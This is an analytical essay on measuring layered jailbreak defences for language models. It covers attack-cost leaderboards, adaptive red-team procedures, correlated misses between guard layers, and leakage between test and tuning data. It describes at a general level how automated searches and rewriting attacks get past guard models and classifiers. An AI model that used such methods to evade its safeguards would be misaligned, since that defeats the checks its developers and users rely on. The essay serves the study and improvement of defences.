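FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is relevant to this objection because it reports how much an attack costs. An attack on Grok 4.5, for example, cost $58, while testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The testers assembled their 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks from 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. One experienced tester built all the expert-guided ones by hand. The forbidden requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. They ran it on all 72, to see whether it was universal, only if it worked on at least half of those too.

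The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search of Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable, so FAR.AI also estimated the price for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first confirmed success. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the price of a universal jailbreak for hacking with Grok 4.5 at $24 by the first method and $206 by the second, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first check.

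The announcement also overstates the result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in any one domain, and it lists no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's estimate for the strongest models, above $14,200, comes from a different kind of calculation, since there were no successes to divide by. Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random draws include none of them is

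(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After 1,000 draws without a success, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks are universal. An attacker who drew at random would then need more than 333 attempts on average to find one. FAR.AI uses this rule and multiplies by the cost of testing each attack.

The result is a lower bound on the average cost of one way of searching. It assumes the attacker has FAR.AI's software, draws at random from the same collection and learns nothing from the answers. Because it bounds an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true share were 0.3%, someone who spent a tenth of the average cost would have almost a 10% chance of success. The bound also depends heavily on how long the testers searched. FAR.AI gives the same figure of $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,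 two models it broke easily in other domains.

The grading may also have missed some successful attacks. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that FAR.AI's automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the graders missed that share everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be scored at about 69%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The sample contained no real jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the graders' miss rate for those models is unknown.

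FAR.AI also left out every method that revises an attack after seeing the target's answers, which matters more for the argument about budgets. Its test was therefore static, although its combinations were new. FAR.AI says that adaptive methods cost more but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that a model can have one even if such a test doesn't find it.

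The leaderboard supports one part of the objection. Under identical attacks, some products cost more than a hundred times as much to break as others, a difference that testers would miss if they asked only whether each product could be broken. Testers who measure time have also found large differences. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though his team still broke every system it tested (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Such measurements go out of date quickly. OpenAI already claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

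But a price of $14,200 wouldn't deter a criminal group or a government, even if it were exact. It is less than the $20,000 in prizes that Nasr and colleagues offered, which attracted enough people to beat every challenge they set. A developer can judge from the cost of an attack which attackers the defence might stop, so the test has to use attackers who adapt and measure how their success grows with effort.

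### A procedure for adaptive testing

The developers of the example defence could first attack it themselves. Nasr and colleagues recommend this because a defence's designers are often best placed to see its weaknesses. The designers also have the most to gain from a low attack success rate, so the published result should come from outside testers. Outsiders can have the opposite bias, because breaking a defence attracts more attention than failing to break it. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on the budget, the definition of a successful attack, and the testers' right to publish whatever they find.

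The testers then need a full description of the three layers, including what each one inspects and what happens when it flags something. The success rate of attacks on MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attackers knew how the defence worked, so a test without this information can understate how often attacks succeed. The developers should also fix every threshold before the test and measure the false-positive rate at the same settings. Otherwise they could make the defence stricter for the test and relax it for customers.

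Next, the testers run the same attacks on the model with and without the defence. Without the undefended result, they might credit the defence with refusals that come from the model itself, as would happen in a static test on GPT-5 Mini. They should use both automated search and human attackers, and restart the search several times because its results vary. A person has to check every attack that the search marks as successful.

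Suppose outside testers do this for the example defence. They run the automated search on the 50 forbidden tasks in its benchmark, allowing up to 800 attempts at each, and count a task as accomplished if any attempt gets a complete answer. In the original static test, 20 attempts at each task accomplished 2 of the 50.

| Attempts per task | Tasks accomplished by the search | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
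| 20 | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| 200 | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| 400 | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| 800 | 27 of 50 | 54% |

A team of five people then spends 100 hours on the same tasks and accomplishes 33, including 9 that the search did not. Together, the people and the search accomplish 36 of the 50 tasks, or 72%.

The most relevant row of this table depends on how much effort the reader expects attackers to make. If the developers close an account after 20 flagged messages, the first row roughly shows what a casual user with one account could do. The last row is closer to what someone could do with many accounts, or with a private copy of the guard model to practise on. Going from 400 to 800 attempts helped the search succeed on only one more task, while the people succeeded on nine more by working differently. The human result needs its own measure of effort, such as hours and pay, because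 an attempt by a person is not equivalent to one by a program.

The testers should also decide before they start when they will stop. A developer who can end the test at any time will be tempted to stop while the figures look good, and testers who can continue indefinitely will probably break something eventually. A simple rule would be to limit the search to 800 attempts per task and the people to 100 hours. Stopping after a run of failures is riskier, because an attack can improve suddenly after making no progress, as the attack on Data Sentinel did. If the developers patch the defence during the test, the count has to start again, since the earlier attempts were against a different system.

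A confidence interval for the 72% would apply only to these attackers and this budget. The rule that FAR.AI used works for random draws from a known collection, and a human attacker's next good idea is not a random draw. For the same reason, a test with no successful attacks would show only that these testers had failed. Nasr and colleagues say that evaluators should try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that even if they fail, this would not prove the defence robust.

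The report should therefore list what the testers did not try. For the example defence, the list might include languages other than English, images, conversations lasting several days, and attackers with expert knowledge of chemistry. FAR.AI stated that its standard leaves out adaptive methods, which lets a reader see how little the $14,200 covers. The developers can also keep the defence available for others to attack. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to publish their code and make it easy for people to try their own inputs, since an outsider may think of an attack that the original team did not consider.

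## Measuring the layers together instead of multiplying their scores

The example defence's developers got their 0.2% by multiplying the three layers' miss rates, which is valid only if the layers' misses are independent. Developers often assume they are, because the layers look so different. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, cites security literature that recommends layering on these grounds, but reports finding no study that had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs.

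### The correlation between two layers' misses

Suppose that two layers examine the same attacks. The share that both of them miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses by itself, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if one layer's miss gives no information about the other's, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the product the developers calculate, and the second is the error in using that product alone.

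For the example defence's input filter and guard model, multiplying gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. The square root is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Now suppose that the developers collect 1,000 new attacks, and that each layer misses the same share of these as before but with a correlation of 0.5. The joint miss rate is then

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8%.

| 1,000 new attacks | Guard model catches | Guard model misses |
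|---|---|---|
| Input filter catches | 780 | 20 |
| Input filter misses | 120 | 80 |

The guard model still misses 10% of all attacks, but it misses 40% (80 of 200) of those that get past the filter, which are the only ones it is needed for. If the output classifier misses 10% of attacks independently of the other two layers, the whole defence lets through 0.8% of attacks, four times the published figure. If the classifier's misses instead have a correlation of 0.5 with the joint misses of the other two layers, the defence lets through 4.9%.

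A correlation of 0.5 is higher than it sounds. When two layers have different miss rates, their correlation can't reach 1. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, where *p*₁ is the smaller rate:

ρ_max = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))).

For miss rates of 10% and 20%, this is two thirds. At that value, the filter would miss every attack that the guard model misses, so adding it would block no more attacks.

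The developers' test of the complete system, with 2 successes in 1,000 attacks, does not rule out a substantial correlation between the filter's misses and the guard model's. The 95% interval for the success rate reaches 0.72%. At that rate, if the output classifier is independent, the filter and the guard model could both be missing 7.2% of the benchmark, which would mean a correlation of about 0.43. Counting the attacks that both the filter and the guard model missed would be a better test, and the developers can do this because they have already run each layer by itself on the same 1,000 attacks. They should find about 20 if the two layers are independent and about 80 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1,000 attacks are enough to tell those apart. This only works if every layer examines every attack, including those that an earlier layer would have stopped.

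### Which layers miss the same things

Yang measured joint misses for safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which the safeguards should have blocked 560. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Each alone misses | Both miss, by multiplying | Both miss, as measured |
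|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the scores was accurate for the first pair but off by a factor of almost five for the second. The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

Yang does not claim that the patterns and the judges are independent, because the test produced too few joint misses to establish that. Nobody adapted the test actions to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them. A low correlation between layers also doesn't mean that each layer works well. The patterns missed 53% of the actions in a set from cloud computing and similar areas, which they did not target.

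A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it would add. A set of extra patterns for cloud computing lowered the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but stopped none of the actions that any three of the judges had all missed. A developer choosing a new layer should therefore test it on what the existing layers let through. Suppose the example defence's developers have two candidates. One catches 90% of the 1,000 new attacks but only 10 of the 80 that the filter and the guard model both miss. The other catches 60% overall but 50 of those 80, so it adds five times as much to the existing defence.

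Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their activation probe for jailbreaks correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They think this lower correlation is why a probe and a classifier work so well together. They had trained the probe on the same kind of data as the classifiers, so the lower correlation probably comes from the different inputs each layer uses.

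### Seven layers around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most detailed test of a layered jailbreak defence. They protected two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven layers. Four are types that the example defence or other products use: a likelihood filter, a guard model, and two activation probes, one early in the protected model and one in the middle. The other three are a statistic for detecting unusual tokens, a system prompt that primes the model to refuse, and a vote, in which the model answers several slightly altered copies of the prompt and the defence returns one of the majority answers.

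The forbidden requests were 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench. An automated search wrote a prompt for each behaviour and adapted it to the layer it faced. The researchers repeated every search three times. They also tried an attack in which a language model read the protected model's reply and rewrote its own prompt. This attack was typically allowed 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the search.

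The table shows the results for Vicuna with each layer used alone. The last column is the share of 100 harmless prompts that got no answer.

| Layer in place | Success of the search | Success of the rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
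| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming system prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six layers made no measurable difference. A developer who saw only this column would keep the guard model and might drop the rest.

The rewriting attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the budget, so extra effort can't explain its success. The researchers think that it rewords a request until the guard model classifies it as harmless, whereas the guard model flags the search's prompts as jailbreak attempts. They point out that the guard model still defeats 81% of rewriting attempts, but 78% fail even against the bare model. The system prompt was the best layer against the rewriting attack but did nothing against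 the search.

### Three questions about shared failure

"Do these layers fail together?" can mean three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each separately.

A tester can measure three things. The first is whether the layers fail on the same behaviours when the attacker writes a fresh prompt for each layer. The second is whether the same prompt passes two layers, which the correlation formula describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled defence.

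Two layers can be vulnerable on the same behaviour even if no tested prompt gets past both. Suppose an attacker gets a forbidden recipe past the example defence's filter with one prompt and past its guard model with another. Both layers are vulnerable on that behaviour, but if each layer catches the prompt that got past the other, neither prompt gets through the pair. Testing the assembled defence can give a different result again, because its layers run in order and some of them change what the next one receives.

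#### The same behaviours

The six layers on Vicuna other than the guard model form 15 pairs. When each layer faced its own attacks, these pairs had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. By themselves, those figures would suggest that the layers share many weaknesses.

The researchers also ran the search three times against the model with no defence. The results of those runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, with a range of 0.56 to 0.66, although there were no layers to share a weakness. Five of the pairs had a correlation above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range for the undefended runs. The study therefore can't distinguish the correlation between two different layers from the correlation between two runs of the same attack.

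Most of the correlation comes from the behaviours, because some are easier to get out of the model than others. This alone can make the misses of two unrelated layers correlate. Suppose that 100 of the example defence's 1,000 new attacks are hard for any layer to catch. The filter and the guard model each miss 90 of these. Of the other 900, the filter misses 110 and the guard model misses 10. Even if the two layers are independent within each group, about 82 attacks get past both, almost the same number as with a correlation of 0.5. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation of the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

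The layers are still not independent, but the study can't establish that similar mechanisms cause their shared misses. The two probes should have shown this most clearly, since they read the same model and learned from the same data, but their correlation was only trivially higher than the next pair's. The early probe was also better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the probes may have little in common as detectors of harm. The layers may instead fail together because they all surround the same model. To test that, researchers would have to keep the layers fixed and vary the model.

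The number of repeats also affected the results. On Vicuna, no pair was above the undefended model's level after two runs, but five were after the third. On Llama-2, the first two undefended runs had a correlation of 0.50, but adding a third lowered the average to 0.30.

#### The same prompts

The researchers then ran the 800 final prompts from all their searches on Vicuna through every layer. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on whatever the bare model answered. The unusual-token statistic blocked 7 of the 800, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

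The study found the explanation only because its comparison included the model with no defence. Without that baseline, a tester would have reported that two layers always fail together, when neither layer had any effect.

On Llama-2, by contrast, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The outcomes with and without the probe therefore had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that a layer can have a high detection rate on attacks that were never a danger. The example defence's benchmark avoids this problem because all 1,000 of its attacks work on the bare model.

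These results come from a single repeat of the search, so they have no estimate of random variation.

#### The assembled defence

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the search to attack whole combinations of layers on Vicuna. They predicted the result from separate tests by counting the behaviours on which every layer had failed when attacked alone. This is more careful than multiplying the layers' scores, because it accounts for layers that fail on the same behaviours.

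| Combination | Attack success, measured | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and unusual-token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Unusual-token statistic and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

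The full set of seven layers blocked attacks so often that the three figures can't be told apart, so the researchers also tested the other six without the guard model. In every other row, the attack succeeded more often against the combined layers than the separate tests predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers together beat the best of the six by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted gain. The result was similar on Llama-2, where the search succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours against the six layers, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

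Alotaibi and Ahmed blame the gap on layers that interact, but luck could explain much of it. A search sometimes fails on a behaviour that it could have reached. If two searches of the bare model each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of the behaviours. That is almost exactly the prediction for the three pairs that barely hindered the attack. A prediction made this way will therefore be too low even for layers that do nothing, and counting more layers can only lower it further. Either explanation leads to the same advice, which is to attack the complete system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, report that staged attacks on safeguard pipelines have succeeded.

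### False refusals also fail to add up

Testing the layers separately also underestimated how many harmless prompts the full defence would refuse. On Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven layers when each was tested alone. The assembled defence refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself.

Two of the layers are probably responsible, because they change how the model answers instead of just allowing or blocking a request. The system prompt makes the model more cautious, and the vote rewords the question. Together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone, and they change the model's internal state before the probes read it.

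On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, the assembled defence refused 398 (99.5%), compared with the 90% predicted from the separate tests. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic. The 100 prompts in the first set are counterparts of the harmful ones, and the model without any defence refused 8% of them and 16% of the OR-Bench prompts. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of what ordinary users would experience. It shows that seven layers can make a model nearly useless for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even though the researchers had set every adjustable threshold to block only about 1% of a collection of general instructions.

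When layers overlap, they catch fewer attacks together, but they also refuse fewer harmless prompts. The seven layers together refused 60% of harmless prompts. The separate tests would have predicted 81% if the refusals had been independent, but the layers often refused the same prompts. A layer that behaves very differently from the rest may catch more attacks, but it may also refuse harmless prompts that the others would have allowed.

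### What the graders disagreed about

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge which attacks had succeeded, and they checked its reliability unusually thoroughly. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time, even though they had set it to be as repeatable as possible. So they had it grade each answer five times and used the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second grader from another company judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks, so the refusals were not a random sample. Counting every refusal as a failed attack would have understated the search's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers.

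The two graders agreed on between 78% and 87% of a further sample of answers, depending on the repeat. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 as successful attacks, compared with 402 for the automated grading. Where the grader's five verdicts were split, the majority matched the researcher's label only 56% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had chosen difficult answers for most of this sample, so the grader would do better on typical ones. The human labels aren't an independent standard either, because they all came from one of the researchers.

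Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, so they don't undermine the guard model's result against the search, but they could easily explain the small differences among the other layers. When the researchers substituted the human labels, attack success rose by up to 6 percentage points per layer, and none of the 15 pairs still had a higher rate than the undefended model.

### How far the seven-layer study reaches

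The two protected models, Vicuna and Llama-2, each have about 7 billion parameters and are three years old. The researchers chose Vicuna as their main model because it is weakly protected. Correlation can't be measured for a layer that never fails and is unreliable for one that rarely does, so the method works best on weak defences, which least need studying. On Llama-2 without added defences, the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, and several comparisons became too noisy to use.

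The study also used only one benchmark, single messages instead of conversations, and one order of layers. Putting the same seven layers in another order would create a different defence, particularly where one layer changes the prompt that the next one receives. None of the percentages can be assumed to apply to a commercial product. Testing layers together would probably still give different results from testing them separately, because the difference comes from luck in the attacks and from layers altering each other's inputs, neither of which is specific to old models.

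### Which combinations help, and what they cost

Luo and Han compared many more combinations, using attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and found that the benefit of an extra layer can be uneven. One pair of input guards cut attack success by 82%, and one pair of output guards cut it by 84%. If the two pairs' misses were independent, all four guards together would leave 2.9% of the original attack success, but they left 5.4%. These figures are averages over five attacks and two models, so the comparison is rough.

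The results for individual attacks are more revealing. Against one attack on Vicuna, the two input guards let through 19% of the forbidden goals and the two output guards let through 56%. All four together still let through 20%, so the output guards added nothing. Against another attack, the input guards let through 48% and the output guards 11%, but all four together let through only 4%.

Luo and Han measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to ordinary questions with those of a reference model. The table shows some of their combinations. The change in usefulness is relative to the same models without a defence.

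| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Size of the added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7 billion parameters | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35 billion | 0.5 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder in the prompt and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43 billion | 2.2 seconds |
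| The same, with the two small input guards | 98.2% | −14.3% | 30 billion | 2.0 seconds |

Moving from the third row to the fourth stops slightly more attacks but lowers usefulness by another 5 percentage points. Some layers added too little protection to justify their drawbacks, wherever the researchers put them. Without any guards, rewriting the prompt cut attack success by at most 31% and reduced usefulness by up to 18%. Adding a likelihood filter to three input guards increased the reduction in attack success only from 94.2% to 95.4%.

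The ranking depends on how one measures the loss to legitimate users. On the two newer models that Luo and Han tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two small input guards lowered usefulness by 6% and 10%, more than either of the larger combinations in the second and third rows. But they refused only 1.2% of the borderline harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 7% to 8% for the larger combinations. A developer who checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong defence for their users.

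Luo and Han picked the best candidates at each stage before combining them, which kept the number of tests manageable. They acknowledge that this could miss two layers that are mediocre alone but work well together.

### Removing one layer at a time

The example defence has only three layers, so its developers can test every useful combination. They ask the outside testers to repeat the automated search of 800 attempts per task, removing one layer at a time and keeping the other layers' thresholds fixed. They also rerun the benchmark's harmless prompts each time.

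| Defence under attack | Tasks accomplished by the search | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 27 of 50 | 1.0% |
| Without the input filter | 28 of 50 | 0.6% |
| Without the guard model | 41 of 50 | 0.7% |
| Without the output classifier | 36 of 50 | 0.8% |

The input filter caught 80% of the original benchmark, but removing it lets the search succeed on only one more task, which is well within the variation between runs. The filter also accounts for 4 of every 10 harmless prompts that the defence blocks. The developers should repeat the search several times before they act on this, and might still keep the filter because it takes little compute and spares the guard model some work. But they could no longer justify it by multiplying the other layers' miss rates by its 20%.

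## Checking whether the test data overlaps with the tuning data

The example defence's guard model catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks in its public benchmark. Its developers trained it on attacks collected from the internet, and some of those may have come from that benchmark, or from the people or software that wrote the benchmark's attacks. The 90% catch rate would then partly reflect the model's familiarity with the attacks. Evaluation leakage happens when information about the test data influences the tuning of a defence and inflates its score. The tuning data include everything the developers used to train a layer, choose between its versions or set its threshold, so leakage can happen even if the training set contains no test prompts.

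### How test data reach the tuning

The simplest kind of overlap is an identical prompt in both sets. Narendra points out in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) that many attack collections reuse prompts from a few older ones, so developers can include duplicates without knowing it. A paraphrase has much the same effect, since a guard model that has learned to flag one wording of a request will probably flag a close rewording.

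Test and tuning attacks can also share a template. Many jailbreaks consist of a fixed wrapper, such as a role-playing story, with a gap for the forbidden request. If the tuning data contain the wrapper, a test prompt that puts a new request into it is not a new kind of attack. The two sets also overlap if they come from the same generator (a program or language model that produces attacks in bulk), because they will share its patterns of phrasing.

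Machine learning developers routinely split one dataset in two, tuning on one half and testing on the other, with no prompt in both. But the halves share the same authors, topics and layout, so the result predicts how the defence would do on more prompts from the same source, rather than on prompts from attackers.

Test data can also leak into tuning through the threshold, because a developer who has seen the test scores can pick whichever threshold does best on that test. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar but smaller risk when they used test data to choose each layer's weight.

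The last route is repeated redesign. Suppose that the developers of the example defence train 20 versions of its guard model, each of which would miss 10% of attacks in the long run, and test them all on the same 1,000 attacks. Some versions will miss fewer than 100 by luck. If their misses are independent, the best of the 20 will miss about 8.2% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real versions would miss many of the same attacks, so luck would make less difference. But the developers may also read the attacks that got through and change the defence to block each one, which tunes it to the test by hand.

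### What each audit can find

| Route | Matching long word sequences | Nearest neighbours by embedding | Holding out whole sources | Retraining without suspect items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Finds them, unless they are very short | Finds them | Removes them, unless another source has copies | Measures their effect |
| Paraphrases | Misses most | Finds close ones | Removes them, unless another source has similar prompts | Measures their effect |
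| Shared templates or generators | Finds only long fixed wording | Finds some | Reveals the effect if no other source shares them | Measures their effect, if someone has identified them |
| Two halves of one dataset | Misses the problem | Finds some of it | Reveals the effect | Measures the effect |
| Thresholds set on test data | No use | No use | Helps only if the developer sets the threshold without the held-out source | No use |
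| Repeated redesign | No use | No use | Helps only the first time | No use |

To match word sequences, an auditor takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test prompt and searches the tuning data for it. The search takes little compute, and a match is hard to dispute. But the search misses a copy in which one word in every 13 has been changed, and it can't flag even an exact copy of a prompt of 12 words or fewer, because the prompt contains no 13-word run. The result also depends a good deal on the run length. In Narendra's audit, 4.73% of the prompts in one attack collection shared a seven-word run with other collections, and none shared a 13-word run.

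Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, used this method to check a guard model for AI agents. They searched its training data for runs of 1 to 13 words from their two test benchmarks and found no matches at 10 or 13 words. They conclude that their results reflect generalisation and not memorisation, but the search only rules out word-for-word copying. GPT-5.4 had rewritten many of the training tasks, which would break up long matches even where the original tasks overlapped with the test data. The search also covered only tasks and tool descriptions, not the templates that carry the attackers' instructions, so the guard model could have been trained on similar ones.

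An embedding model can help find paraphrases because it turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The auditor finds the tuning example closest to each test prompt and scores their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Narendra treats 0.85 or more as a strong paraphrase, and accepts a data source only if at most 5% of its prompts reach that score and at most 5% share a 13-word run with the other sources. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, failed because about 15% and 10% of their prompts, respectively, had a strong paraphrase in the other sources. AdvBench had little overlap in 13-word runs, so matching words alone would not have caught its paraphrases.

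*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The researchers used similarity cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.80, but their scores aren't comparable with Narendra's because they used a different embedding model. When they compared only the task instructions, at least 99.7% of the examples in each test benchmark scored below 0.90. At the lower cut-off, up to a quarter of a benchmark's examples had a close match in the training data. For comparison, the average similarity between a training example and its nearest neighbour in the training data was about 0.8, while the average for test examples was 0.64 to 0.74.

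The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped much more. In one benchmark, 29% of the examples had tool descriptions with a similarity score of 0.90 or more against the training data. This might be harmless, since any two tools that read email will have similar descriptions. To check whether the overlap had helped the model, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example that contained a tool too similar to one in the benchmarks, leaving 2,814 of the 3,000 examples, and trained the model again. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on one benchmark and rose by about 3 on each of the others.

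The overlap in tools therefore probably doesn't explain the scores. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of the difference is random. The check also didn't cover 4,000 further examples used to train the final StepGuard. Retraining is the most direct of these methods, but usually only the developer can do it, and it tests only the overlap that someone already suspects.

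Comparing the test and tuning data won't reveal whether a developer repeatedly redesigned a defence in response to its test results. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping one test set unopened until the design is final. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this with StepGuard. After training it, they took 100 recorded agent runs from an unrelated dataset, checked them by hand, and used none of them to choose settings or a model version. StepGuard judged 82% of the runs correctly, close to its averages of 83% and 85% on the two groups of benchmarks. With only 100 runs, the true figure could easily be 7 points higher or lower. The set can also serve as an unseen test only once, because the developers of the next version will already know how the last one did on it.

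### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper, measured how much testing a classifier on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on can inflate its score. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were attacks or harmful requests and the rest were ordinary text. Fomin then trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to tell the two apart, and tested it in two ways. For the usual test, cross-validation, Fomin mixed all the datasets, trained the probe on four fifths of the prompts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had been used for testing. For the stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

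Fomin scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about one in 250 to about one in 11. The official test files that came with six of the datasets did not reveal this drop. The probe scored 0.997 on them because their prompts came from the same sources as its training data.

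The table shows the probe's accuracy on those six datasets. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
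| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The probe's false-positive rate on these emails was 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. Leakage can therefore cause a test to understate false alarms as well as missed attacks.

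The AUC also fell on three other models, by between 8 and 16.5 points. The attacks the probe missed varied greatly by model. When the probe had not been trained on InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections aimed at agents, it caught 98.9% of those attacks with Llama but none with Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest model. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for every model, so a developer could not have predicted either result from them.

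Part of the explanation may be that 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A probe can do well on these by recognising the dataset, for instance by learning that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. A second classifier using the same activations identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points in five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts. Fomin also found that 14 of the 50 most influential features in a related classifier depended on particular datasets. Removing them lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried came close to eliminating the gap.

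Holding out one dataset is still too lenient a test if a similar one stays in the training data. The probe detected 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when they were held out one at a time, but 45% when both were held out together. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. A duplicate stays in the training data when only one of its datasets is held out, so the results may slightly overstate the probe's accuracy on harmless text.

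Choosing which layer of the model to read may also have leaked information from the test data. For the three other models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the held-out datasets. This probably affected the results, since average accuracy on Llama ranged from 72% to 82% depending on the layer. Narendra, who attached probes to guard models, avoided the problem by choosing the layer using only the training sources, holding out one attack source and one harmless source each time, and leaving the threshold at its default. But Narendra audited only the probes' data, not the data used to train the guard models themselves. One of these, WildGuard, had been trained on data closely related to some of the tests.

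### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

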